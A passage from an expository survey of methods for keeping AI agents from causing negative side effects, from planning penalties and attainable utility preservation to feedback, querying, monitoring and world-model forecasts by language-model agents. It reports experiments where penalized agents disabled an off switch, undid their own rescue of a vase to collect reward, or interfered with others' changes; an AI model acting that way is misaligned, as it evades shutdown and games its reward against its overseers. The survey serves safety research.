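| | Goal side effects | not reported | 0 | 16.2 s |

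In the wildlife problem, minimizing changed fluents left all three animal goals blocked, while minimizing blocked goals left only one blocked. In floortile-a, where robots paint floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* explains that no robot can stand on a painted tile. A single painted tile or parked robot could therefore cut off another robot's route, yet it adds no more to the count of changed fluents than a change that affects nobody. In storage-c, reducing the number of changes did unblock both goals. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a plan is harmless, and the count also depends on the choice of fluents, as Fodor's fridgeon example shows.

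The increase from 0.5 to 38 seconds is only a rough measure of how much minimizing goal side effects slows planning, because those runs used a different planner. Objects irrelevant to the task also slow the method down. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in storage-c, the time to find a plan with the fewest changes rose from 7 to 163.5 seconds.

Researchers are still developing methods that count changes. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) uses a similar translation to minimize the number of fluents that differ between the first and last states. On the server, this method would still lead the planner to delete the project folder, because doing so changes fewer fluents.

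Goal side effects are a better measure of harm to others, but the planner needs to know whose goals to include. Klassen et al. warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list might disrupt other goals more than it would have otherwise. Their method also assumes that other agents act only after the plan is finished, so it does not cover a colleague who uses the server while the plan runs.

### Penalties for lost options

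Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to penalize side effects without a list of other people's goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of the agent's reward at each step:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

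Their own measure, relative reachability, is based on which states the agent can still get to. R(x; y) is the largest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, R(x; y) is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss over the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

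Averaging over all states makes the penalty depend on the size of the damage. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

To calculate relative reachability for the server, we describe each state by which of the three items exist, which gives eight states, and set γ to 1. If nothing has been deleted, the agent can reach all eight. Without the project folder it can reach four, so the penalty is 4/8. Without the cache and the logs it can reach only two, so the penalty is 6/8. Deleting the project folder again has the lower penalty.

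If the model includes actions that rebuild the cache and the logs, deleting them no longer incurs a penalty, because the agent can still reach every state. Deleting the folder still incurs a penalty of 4/8. So the penalty protects the folder only if the model includes actions that replace the other two items but none that replaces the folder.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by reward instead of by states. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted future reward the agent could get from the i-th function after doing a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

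R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The idea is that breaking something tends to make many objectives harder to achieve, probably including the correct one, which the designer failed to write down. In a small grid where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, five random reward functions were enough to keep it from doing so.

The weight λ must be chosen carefully because finishing the task is itself penalized. In these tests, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can get no auxiliary reward. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then 0, the fraction is 1, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With the default λ of 0.67, the net reward is 0.33. If λ is above 1, it is negative, and the agent never finishes the task.

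AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off. An agent that disables its off switch keeps options it would otherwise have lost, which a penalty for losses alone would not discourage. In tests by Turner and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses did disable the switch. However, AUP also penalizes the agent for useful improvements.

Both penalties measure only what the agent can do. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents cannot. Similarly, a software agent could move the project folder to a directory that only it can open, without losing any options.

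### Baselines and interference with other people's changes

The choice of baseline determines which changes count against the agent. Each of the three common choices can create a harmful incentive:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Example of a harmful incentive on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state before the agent acted | Prevent a colleague from deleting their own old files |
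| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | Save a folder from a scheduled deletion, collect the reward, then delete the folder |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Unlock a folder to copy a file, then leave it unlocked although a nightly clean-up will delete it |

A starting-state baseline can cause interference, where the agent prevents changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and AUP's measure, because states with uneaten sushi would be out of reach once the person ate it. With the other two baselines, it left the sushi alone.

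The inaction baseline avoids this because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

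Stepwise inaction removes that incentive because it penalizes the agent only once for each action. To catch delayed effects, the program simulates doing nothing after the action and compares the result with that of doing nothing from the start of that step. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later in the first simulation.

An agent that simulates delayed effects may still fail to prevent them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, which it has to do to complete its task. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. If the penalty also covers gains, as in AUP, closing the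 door could increase it.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they note that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

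Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five small grid environments. AUP with stepwise inaction passed all five tests when the agent had a perfect model of the environment. The agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the rescued vase back when the baseline was inaction. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

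An agent can also interfere deliberately. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints so that an agent would clean up after other people and stop them from breaking things. They expected users to find this extremely annoying and pointed out that the agent might tidy up while someone was still working.

### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. The agent gets extra reward for remaining able to complete a random future task, and each future task is to reach some state. To prevent interference, the program also simulates a second agent that follows the baseline from the beginning. If every action has a certain outcome, the extra reward is

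β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's actual state, and n′ is the number from the baseline state. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that.

Taking the minimum prevents interference. If a person would eat the sushi by default, a future task that needs the sushi is impossible from the baseline state, so γⁿ′ is 0. The agent gets no reward for that task whether or not it takes the sushi away.

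Krakovna and colleagues say that a method creates an interference incentive if it makes some other behaviour better than the baseline when the agent has no task. They prove that their method creates no such incentive when the outcome of every action is certain. In the sushi test, the agent interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the largest puzzle, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, the network version reduced side effects from 3 to about 1 per episode.

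They recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the task, because this gives the agent a reason to close the door. But such a baseline also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases, the agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action. To tell the cases apart, it needs to know that saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means of leaving the house.

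### Larger environments and later methods

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the largest of the early experiments. The researchers used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. AUP used only one auxiliary reward function, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

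In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. The results were weaker in the other tasks. In one, AUP caused about three-quarters as many side effects as the agent with no penalty, and in another it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. The agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew.

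They also tested a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks without random new cells, the agent with this penalty earned less reward than the AUP agent, but it caused fewer side effects in two of them. In the task with random new cells, it usually earned no reward. Penalizing changes from the starting state may therefore work in a static world, but not in one where many changes have nothing to do with the agent.

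These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used agents much weaker than current ones, so their success rates are out of date. However, the incentives follow from the formulas, and a more capable agent would probably act on them more effectively.

Later work keeps the comparison with a baseline but changes what the penalty measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalizes only negative changes, which avoids discouraging improvements but loses AUP's protection of the off switch. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action that the designer chooses or takes from a baseline policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary rewards with scores from separate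 evaluators and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works.

Setting the weight remains difficult because an agent can avoid most penalties by doing nothing. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the weight λ was high enough. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap" and reports that agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome never succeeded in any run. It recommends penalizing only actions, not omissions. This rule keeps the agent useful, but it would not penalize the agent for leaving the door open.

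### When the model lacks the fluent

If the designer removes project-exists from the server model, the agent can still free space by deleting the folder, but its model no longer represents the loss. The table shows the penalty for each way of freeing space, before and after this change. The relative reachability penalties are for an agent that can rebuild the cache and the logs.

| Method | With project-exists: folder / cache and logs | Without it: folder / cache and logs |
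|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb(project-exists) | forbidden / allowed | the owner cannot state the constraint |
| Fluent side effects | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Goal side effects (colleague's build) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Relative reachability | 4/8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The methods that protected the folder no longer do. The goal side effects method fails because, in the model, the build is now possible whether or not the folder exists. If the designer also removes the build from the model, it can't be on the list of goals. AUP and the future-task method fail, like relative reachability, because they cannot assign different values to two states that are identical in the model.

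Counting changes gives a worse result, because the count includes only changes to the cache and the logs. If both ways of freeing space took equally long, an agent without a penalty might choose either, but an agent that minimized fluent side effects would always delete the folder. A penalty based on an incomplete model can therefore push the agent towards effects the model omits.

Agents that learn from observation depend less on the designer's list of fluents. In SafeLife, nobody told the AUP agent that green cells mattered, but it could see them in the area around it. This helps only if the agent's observations show the thing that changes. For example, a software agent that never lists the project folder may not observe that a file has disappeared from it. Turner and colleagues had not tested AUP in environments where the agent sees only part of the state.

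The same failure occurs if the model includes project-exists but omits an action's effect on it. For example, the model may omit that clearing a cache deletes the folder the cache links to. The planner then finds no violation of dont-disturb(project-exists) and no blocked goal, so it accepts clear-cache as harmless.

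## What can be done about effects that the model does not contain?

If no level of an agent's model contains the affected fluent or the cause of the change, the agent cannot find the effect by refining its plan, and a penalty calculated from the model will not include it. The agent has to get the missing information from outside the model, which it can do by asking people, watching what its actions do, or trying an action on a small scale first.

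### Seven properties of negative side effects

The best way to learn about an unmodelled effect depends on what the effect is like. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties:

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | reversible or not | Paint covers a mark on a wall, but nothing restores a broken vase |
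| Avoidability | avoidable or not | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs does so often in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | certain or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall on one slip in five |
| Observability | full, partial or none | A robot can see the scratch it made |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or not | Self-driving cars in Boston stop for seagulls that will not move |

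When seagulls blocked the car, engineers added the missing fact that it can startle the birds by edging forward. Splashing pedestrians doesn't stop the car, so engineers won't learn about it unless someone else reports it.

If people supply the feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions, such as a puddle, that lead to the effect, and not the effect itself.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

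Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, developed a method for agents that start with no knowledge of their side effects. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model doesn't include the fact that pushing a box over a rug dirties the rug, so it takes the shortest route, which crosses one. The method has three steps:

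1. The agent collects feedback on which actions, in which states, have bad side effects.
2. It trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for each action from the features of the state, including in states where it has had no feedback.
3. It replans. Among all plans whose expected reward on the main task is within an amount δ of the best possible, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

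The amount δ is called the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the program solves the task twice, once normally and once without the harmful actions, and takes the difference. If the shortest route takes 12 steps and the shortest route around the rug takes 15, the slack is 3. If the rug covers the whole floor, no slack is large enough, and the user has to decide how much delay to accept.

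The agent can get feedback in several ways, each of which leaves something out:

- A person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions, which is hard to do accurately.
- A person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions. The agent then cannot tell a mild side effect from a severe one.
- A person watches the agent and corrects it, which requires constant attention.
- A person demonstrates the task. The agent treats each of its own choices that differs from the demonstration as harmful, and learns nothing about states the person never visited.
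- The agent explores by itself and receives a penalty when it causes harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these kinds of feedback in simulated box pushing and driving, each on a 15 × 15 grid. The penalty was 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one. With 500 randomly chosen questions, exact penalties and strict approval both reduced side effects significantly. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but sometimes failed to minimize side effects even as more were given. The largest tests used 7,000 questions, far more than most owners would answer.

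Exploration also worked, but the agent must either cause real harm or use a simulator. The agent can learn about dirty rugs from a simulator only if its designer included them, and a designer who knew about the problem could have put it in the agent's model.

The method can handle some effects that have no fluent in the model. For example, the robot needs no fluent for whether the rug is dirty, as long as it can detect the type of surface it is on. When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's state, the learned penalty could depend only on whether the robot was pushing the box, and the robot performed worse.

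The same would happen on a server if the agent's model has no fluent for links in caches. Suppose the agent has cleared 100 caches, 10 of which contained a link to a project folder, and the owner gave a penalty of 10 for each lost folder. The states all look alike to the agent, so it learns an average penalty of 1 for clearing any cache. If every other way of freeing space has a penalty of 2, it will keep clearing caches and lose a folder about one time in ten. However, the inconsistent penalties are useful evidence that the model may lack a feature that matters, although the effect could also be random or the owner inconsistent.

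Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose changing the environment instead of the agent. A person looks at examples of the agent's behaviour and chooses the change with the greatest value of

reduction in penalty − cost of the change

If a person can prevent a penalty of 10 by covering the rug, and the effort of covering it is rated at 3, the net benefit is 7. Covering the rug works even if the agent's model has no features for rugs or dirt, and even if every route crosses the rug. But the person has to know about the side effect and be able to predict what the agent will do.

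### Side effects that depend on history

Some side effects depend on a sequence of actions, as when a plan deletes a server's three backups one at a time. If the owner objects only to losing all three and the model doesn't record how many are left, a fixed penalty for each deletion cannot represent the objection, because the penalty is the same for the first deletion as for the third.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) adds a small memory to the planner in the form of a finite state controller, which is a set of nodes with rules for moving between them. After each action, the controller moves to another node based on a few high-level facts, such as "drove fast" and "pedestrians near a puddle". At the end, it predicts whether the whole sequence of actions caused no side effect, a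 mild one or a severe one. For the backups, the nodes could count deletions.

The program learns the controller from examples that people have labelled. With eight nodes and 75 training examples, it classified 91.4% of new box-pushing sequences correctly. With seven nodes and 300 examples, it classified 89.3% of driving sequences correctly. The planner then treats each pair of a state and a controller node as a single state, and looks for the best policy π that satisfies

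V* − V^π ≤ ζ and expected frequency of side effect c ≤ α_c, for every type c

Here V* is the best possible value on the main task, ζ is the slack, and α_c is the user's tolerance for side effects of type c.

This also lets the new method use the whole slack at once. The 2022 method divides the slack δ among the states, allowing an action only if it is worse than the best action by at most (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose wrapping the box to protect the rug costs 5, and the slack is also 5. With γ = 0.99, the limit in each state is 0.05, so the 2022 method does not let the robot wrap the box, even though the total cost is within the slack.

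The table gives the share of simulated runs with a side effect when the slack was 20%. The earlier method had perfect information about which single actions cause side effects.

| Side effect | No mitigation | Earlier method | With controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the box over a rug | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving fast through a puddle | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Dirtying more than a quarter of the rug | 95% | 95% | 0% |
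| Driving fast through puddles near pedestrians | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The top two rows concern single actions, so the earlier method's failure on them comes from how it divides the slack. That method did much better in the 2022 tests, where the description of box pushing did not include wrapping. The controller method has limits too. With 15% slack, it found no acceptable plan for either box-pushing test. A designer must also supply the high-level facts that the controller reads. If those facts don't show that the agent deleted a backup, the controller cannot count such deletions.

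### Asking which features may change

An agent could also ask before it acts. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into three groups: those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The agent does not change anything in the last group until the user gives permission.

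Asking about everything would be tedious, so the program first finds the relevant features. A feature is relevant if the best permitted plan would change it under some possible set of answers. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a switch in an area with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The carpet, two of the boxes and one door are relevant. The robot does not ask about the third box because no answers would make it worth moving.

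Suppose the agent already has a safe plan and may ask one question about k features, in the hope of finding a better plan. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best plan if it asks about the features in Q and the user would allow changes to those in C. The program chooses the question Q with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

This is the most the agent could lose by asking Q instead of the best alternative question Q′. Suppose the server agent can always free enough space by compressing its own files, which takes 30 minutes. Deleting the project folder would take 1 minute and deleting a video archive would take 4, but the agent can ask the owner about only one of them. If it asks about the folder, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to delete the archive, which loses 30 − 4 = 26 minutes. If it asks about the archive,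 the worst case is the reverse, which loses 30 − 1 = 29 minutes. The agent therefore asks about the folder.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program in 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. Where they compared it with an exhaustive search, the program always found an equally good question, and it scaled much better as k grew. A simpler method that built the question one step at a time often did as well as the program when k was small but did worse as k increased.

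Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that starts with no plan it knows to be safe. It asks the user about one feature at a time, and tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In their example, one route changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The user would allow the change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and each of the other changes with probability 0.6. If the agent starts with the features most likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

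Both methods assume that the agent has a complete model and lacks only the user's permission. An agent with no fluent for links cannot ask whether a cache contains a link. It can ask whether it may clear the cache, but an owner who doesn't know about the link may well agree without either of them foreseeing the consequences.

Asking a person to choose between whole plans may reveal more than asking about one feature, but it takes more of the person's time. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses an existing method in which a planner generates several different plans and the user picks one. A user who knows that clearing a particular cache would break something can choose another plan, even though the model cannot represent the reason. The method works only if at least one of the plans avoids the harm.

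### When the model contains more than the user knows

The agent's model can also represent effects the user has not thought of. Klassen and colleagues point out that planning researchers have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal covers the modelled changes they care about. When a program learns the model from data, the user may not know which fluents it contains or what they mean, such as how little an object must be to count as "small". Users without training may also expect the planner to fill in common-sense restrictions, so they are more likely to set goals that allow harmful side effects.

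A large learned vocabulary also makes some of these effects easier to prevent. A model learned from the records of thousands of servers might include links in caches, which a designer writing a model by hand would probably leave out. The planner could then predict that the folder would be lost, and the penalties and constraints from the previous section would apply.

Klassen and colleagues did not test this argument about future systems, and it depends on what the model learns. A program that learns only the effects relevant to its tasks may leave out the same effects as a human designer, so they recommend that researchers work on learning more of each action's effects. A learned model may also wrongly represent a side effect as impossible, in which case forbidding that effect in the goal may not help.

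In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study what happens when the user and the agent have different models. Users' instructions don't mention states they wrongly think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. Asking these users to list every forbidden state would not reveal the problem.

They also prove that sometimes no reward function works in both models. In their example, one switch leads to a safe final state and another to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. The agent takes no action in a final state, so the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. Any reward that leads the agent to the safe state in the user's model therefore leads it to the unsafe state in the real world. The counterexample depends on this restriction, because a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. Still, it supports their recommendation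 that the agent should try to find out which outcomes the user expects and use its own model to plan for them.

### Changes in what people know and believe

An action can cause harm by changing what people believe, even if everything it moves or deletes is replaceable. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such changes epistemic side effects when the agent's objective does not ask for them. The agent can create a false belief, for example by secretly moving something. It can also leave someone ignorant of where things are, or give them a true belief that leads them into danger.

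To prevent some of these effects, they give the robot an extra reward at the end of its task, in proportion to

E[V(h, s)]

where s is the final state of the world, h is what the person has observed, and V is the reward the person can expect from then on. Both are necessary because the person chooses actions based on what they have seen, but the results depend on the actual state.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The person cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not seen what the robot did. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of the robot's behaviour:

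| Situation | No extra reward | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot accounts for what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs dishes but checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot could knock over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard shows food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

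Without the extra reward, the robot puts everything in the nearest cupboard to save time. When it accounts for what the person has seen, it puts each item back in its original place, which lowers its own reward by 4 units. In the last situation, it closes the cupboard so that the person doesn't find and eat the food.

These results show that the calculation can work when the robot has the right information. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, but a real robot would have to learn it. The method penalizes a false belief only if the belief reduces the person's expected reward. It also still requires a model of the world that includes the wet floor and the expired food.

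Epistemic side effects can also stop the agent from learning about its other mistakes. Suppose the agent deletes the last backup, but a status page still shows three. The owner won't complain about a loss they don't know about, so the agent gets no negative feedback and may do the same thing on the next server.

### Monitoring, reversible steps and small trials

If the model does not contain an effect and the user does not know about it, someone may have to discover it by observation. Planning researchers have used execution monitoring since at least 1972 to check whether a plan is working as expected. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest that a monitor could also keep track of side effects that have occurred or might occur.

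A monitor can record things that the planner's model leaves out. For example, it could list every file on the server before and after each step. If the agent clears a cache and the project folder disappears, comparing the lists will show this even if the planner has no fluent for the folder or the link. The comparison takes little effort on one server, but a household robot would have to look in every cupboard. Comparisons also turn up many harmless differences, such as new temporary files, which a person or program must sort through.

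The monitor detects that the folder is missing only after the agent has deleted it. Monitoring can therefore keep the agent from repeating the mistake, but it can prevent the first loss only if there are early signs of trouble or the agent can undo the step.

Reversing an action may restore only part of what it changed. If a robot takes out a cup and a spoon falls onto the floor, putting the cup back leaves the spoon on the floor. A snapshot of a whole disk is better because it can restore every file, including those missing from the agent's model. But it cannot recall an email or undo what a colleague did while the files were missing. If the agent deletes files to free space, it also needs to store the copies elsewhere, since keeping them on the same disk would defeat the purpose. And if the system keeps snapshots for only a week, a colleague who returns from a two-week holiday may discover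 the loss too late to recover the files.

Small trials can limit the damage from effects that the agent can't undo. If 10 of 100 caches contain links, an agent that clears all of them at once will lose ten folders. If it clears one at a time and checks the disk after each, it can stop after losing one. A few trials may not reveal the problem, however. When each cache has a 10% chance of containing a link, the chance of seeing no loss in n trials is about 0.9ⁿ, so the agent needs 22 trials to bring that chance below 10%.

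Trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale or after a delay. Deleting one of three backups as a test does no harm, and a colleague's script may not react to missing logs until it runs that night. A trial on a copy of the server avoids damage to the original, but the copy may lack the people and programs that depend on the original.

Trials can also miss side effects because their conditions differ from those of the real task. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem of the robot vacuum cleaner catching a sleeping person's hair emerged only after the product reached Asia. No number of trials in homes where nobody lies on the floor would have revealed it.

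## How well do language-model agents foresee the effects of their actions?

Most agents that now work on servers, websites and office accounts have no written model of their actions. Each uses a language model, trained to predict text, to choose what to do. The model reads the user's request and a description of each tool it may use, then writes a tool call, such as one that deletes a file. Another program carries out the call and returns the result as text. A tool description usually contains a name, a sentence or two about the tool's purpose and a list of parameters, but it has no add list or delete list.

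The model has to supply the missing effects from its training and what it has read during the task. This can work better than a fixed list of fluents. Training text includes many accounts of accidents with commands, so a model may account for links in a cache even if nobody has listed them, though this isn't guaranteed. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model can predict plausible text without reliably connecting actions to their consequences. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents mostly lack a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, including its indirect effects.

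### Applying effects that someone has written down

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether a model can apply effects that its input describes, which is a more basic skill than foreseeing unlisted ones. They used 14 small planning domains, such as stacking blocks and loading crates onto trucks. A typical problem describes a starting state in plain language, lists up to 19 actions and asks whether certain facts hold afterwards.

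The method uses a language model to do roughly what the STRIPS update rule does with a formula. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. The program then calls the model once for each action. Each call includes the current state and a description of every action's preconditions and effects, and the model returns the new state of every object. Finally, the model compares the question with the last state.

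The table gives simple averages over the seven domains of ActionReasoningBench, the benchmark with the longest problems. "Directly" means the model answered without this procedure.

| Model | Questions about effects: directly | With ProRAC | State-tracking questions: directly | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 95% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 97% | 75% | 84% |

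The two larger models improved a lot when they updated the state one action at a time, but the smallest did not. The averages also include some poor results. In a domain called Mystery, GPT-4o correctly answered only 45.5% of the questions about effects when asked directly, which is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

Wu and Liu sort the errors by the classical problems they resemble. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, or left an affected object unchanged, which they relate to the frame problem. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, as in the ramification problem. It also overlooked that an action's preconditions were satisfied, or invented extra ones, as in the qualification problem. They give examples of each error but no counts, so we cannot tell which was most common.

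The paper's example of a missed indirect effect is that a block becomes clear when the model takes another block off it. In the usual STRIPS version of blocks world, that change is on the action's add list, so the error looks more like a failure to apply a known effect than a failure to derive a new one.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in the benchmark and corrected them, but they could not check every question. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can apply rules someone has written down, while an agent on a real server also has to think of the rules.

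### World models written by language models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn a description of a situation into a formal model. The formal model specified the players, states, actions, outcome probabilities and what each player could observe. A planner could then search it for side effects.

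For nine simple games, the researchers had written a reference model by hand. They measured coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduced, and precision, the share of the generated structure that the reference supported. They combined these into

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

which is 1 for a perfect match. Each language model wrote three versions of each game. Of the 135 results, 134 ran without internal errors, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the mean F1 was 0.366.

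The models also formalized open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources that affect several people. The researchers compared each of these formalizations with a list of expected features.

| Model | Games: exact matches out of 27 | Games: mean F1 | Situations: coverage | Situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
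| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

In the games, the models mostly added structure. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave one bidding game four bid levels instead of two and expanded it to 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly omitted structure, and GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced only about a fifth of what was expected.

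The scores probably understate the models' ability. A model loses points for choosing a finer or coarser description than the reference, even if both are reasonable, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning for the games. Still, omissions are the more serious error for side effects, because a penalty calculated from the generated model cannot cover anything the language model left out. Hand-written models have the same limitation.

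Such an omission is also hard to notice by running the generated model. All 135 game models passed an automated checklist of expected content, although most had the wrong structure. In one pair of tests, the descriptions differed only in the country named, but Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states for one country and 16 for the other. A planner using these models would compute different reachable outcomes for what may be the same situation.

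### Forecasting what a tool will return

An agent can also forecast consequences in ordinary text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what an environment will show next from the task history and the agent's latest action. It predicts the text on the screen for a terminal and the next screen for an Android phone.

Predicting a command's output is useful for rehearsing tasks, but a perfect prediction can still omit the side effect. On most servers, the standard command for deleting a folder prints nothing when it succeeds, so the correct prediction is no output whether the agent deletes the cache or the project folder. The loss appears only if the agent asks for the predicted output of a later command that lists or uses the project folder.

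Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, compared forecasts that extend different distances ahead. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposes an action. A second, specially trained model forecasts what will follow, and the agent keeps or changes its proposal. In the version they recommend, the second model gives the agent a forecast only when it predicts a pitfall. The tests used 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based world for science experiments, and 165 website tasks in WebArena-Lite.

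| Help for the agent | ScienceWorld, tasks completed | WebArena-Lite, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Forecast of the next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Forecast up to the next subgoal | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Forecast of the whole remaining task | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Advice before the task starts | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| Pitfall warnings | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Pitfall warnings, after further training on task outcomes | 78.9% | 80.4% |

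Forecasting a single step helped little, and forecasting the whole task made the agent slightly worse on websites. Pitfall warnings helped most, but much of their advantage came from further training that the other methods in the table did not receive.

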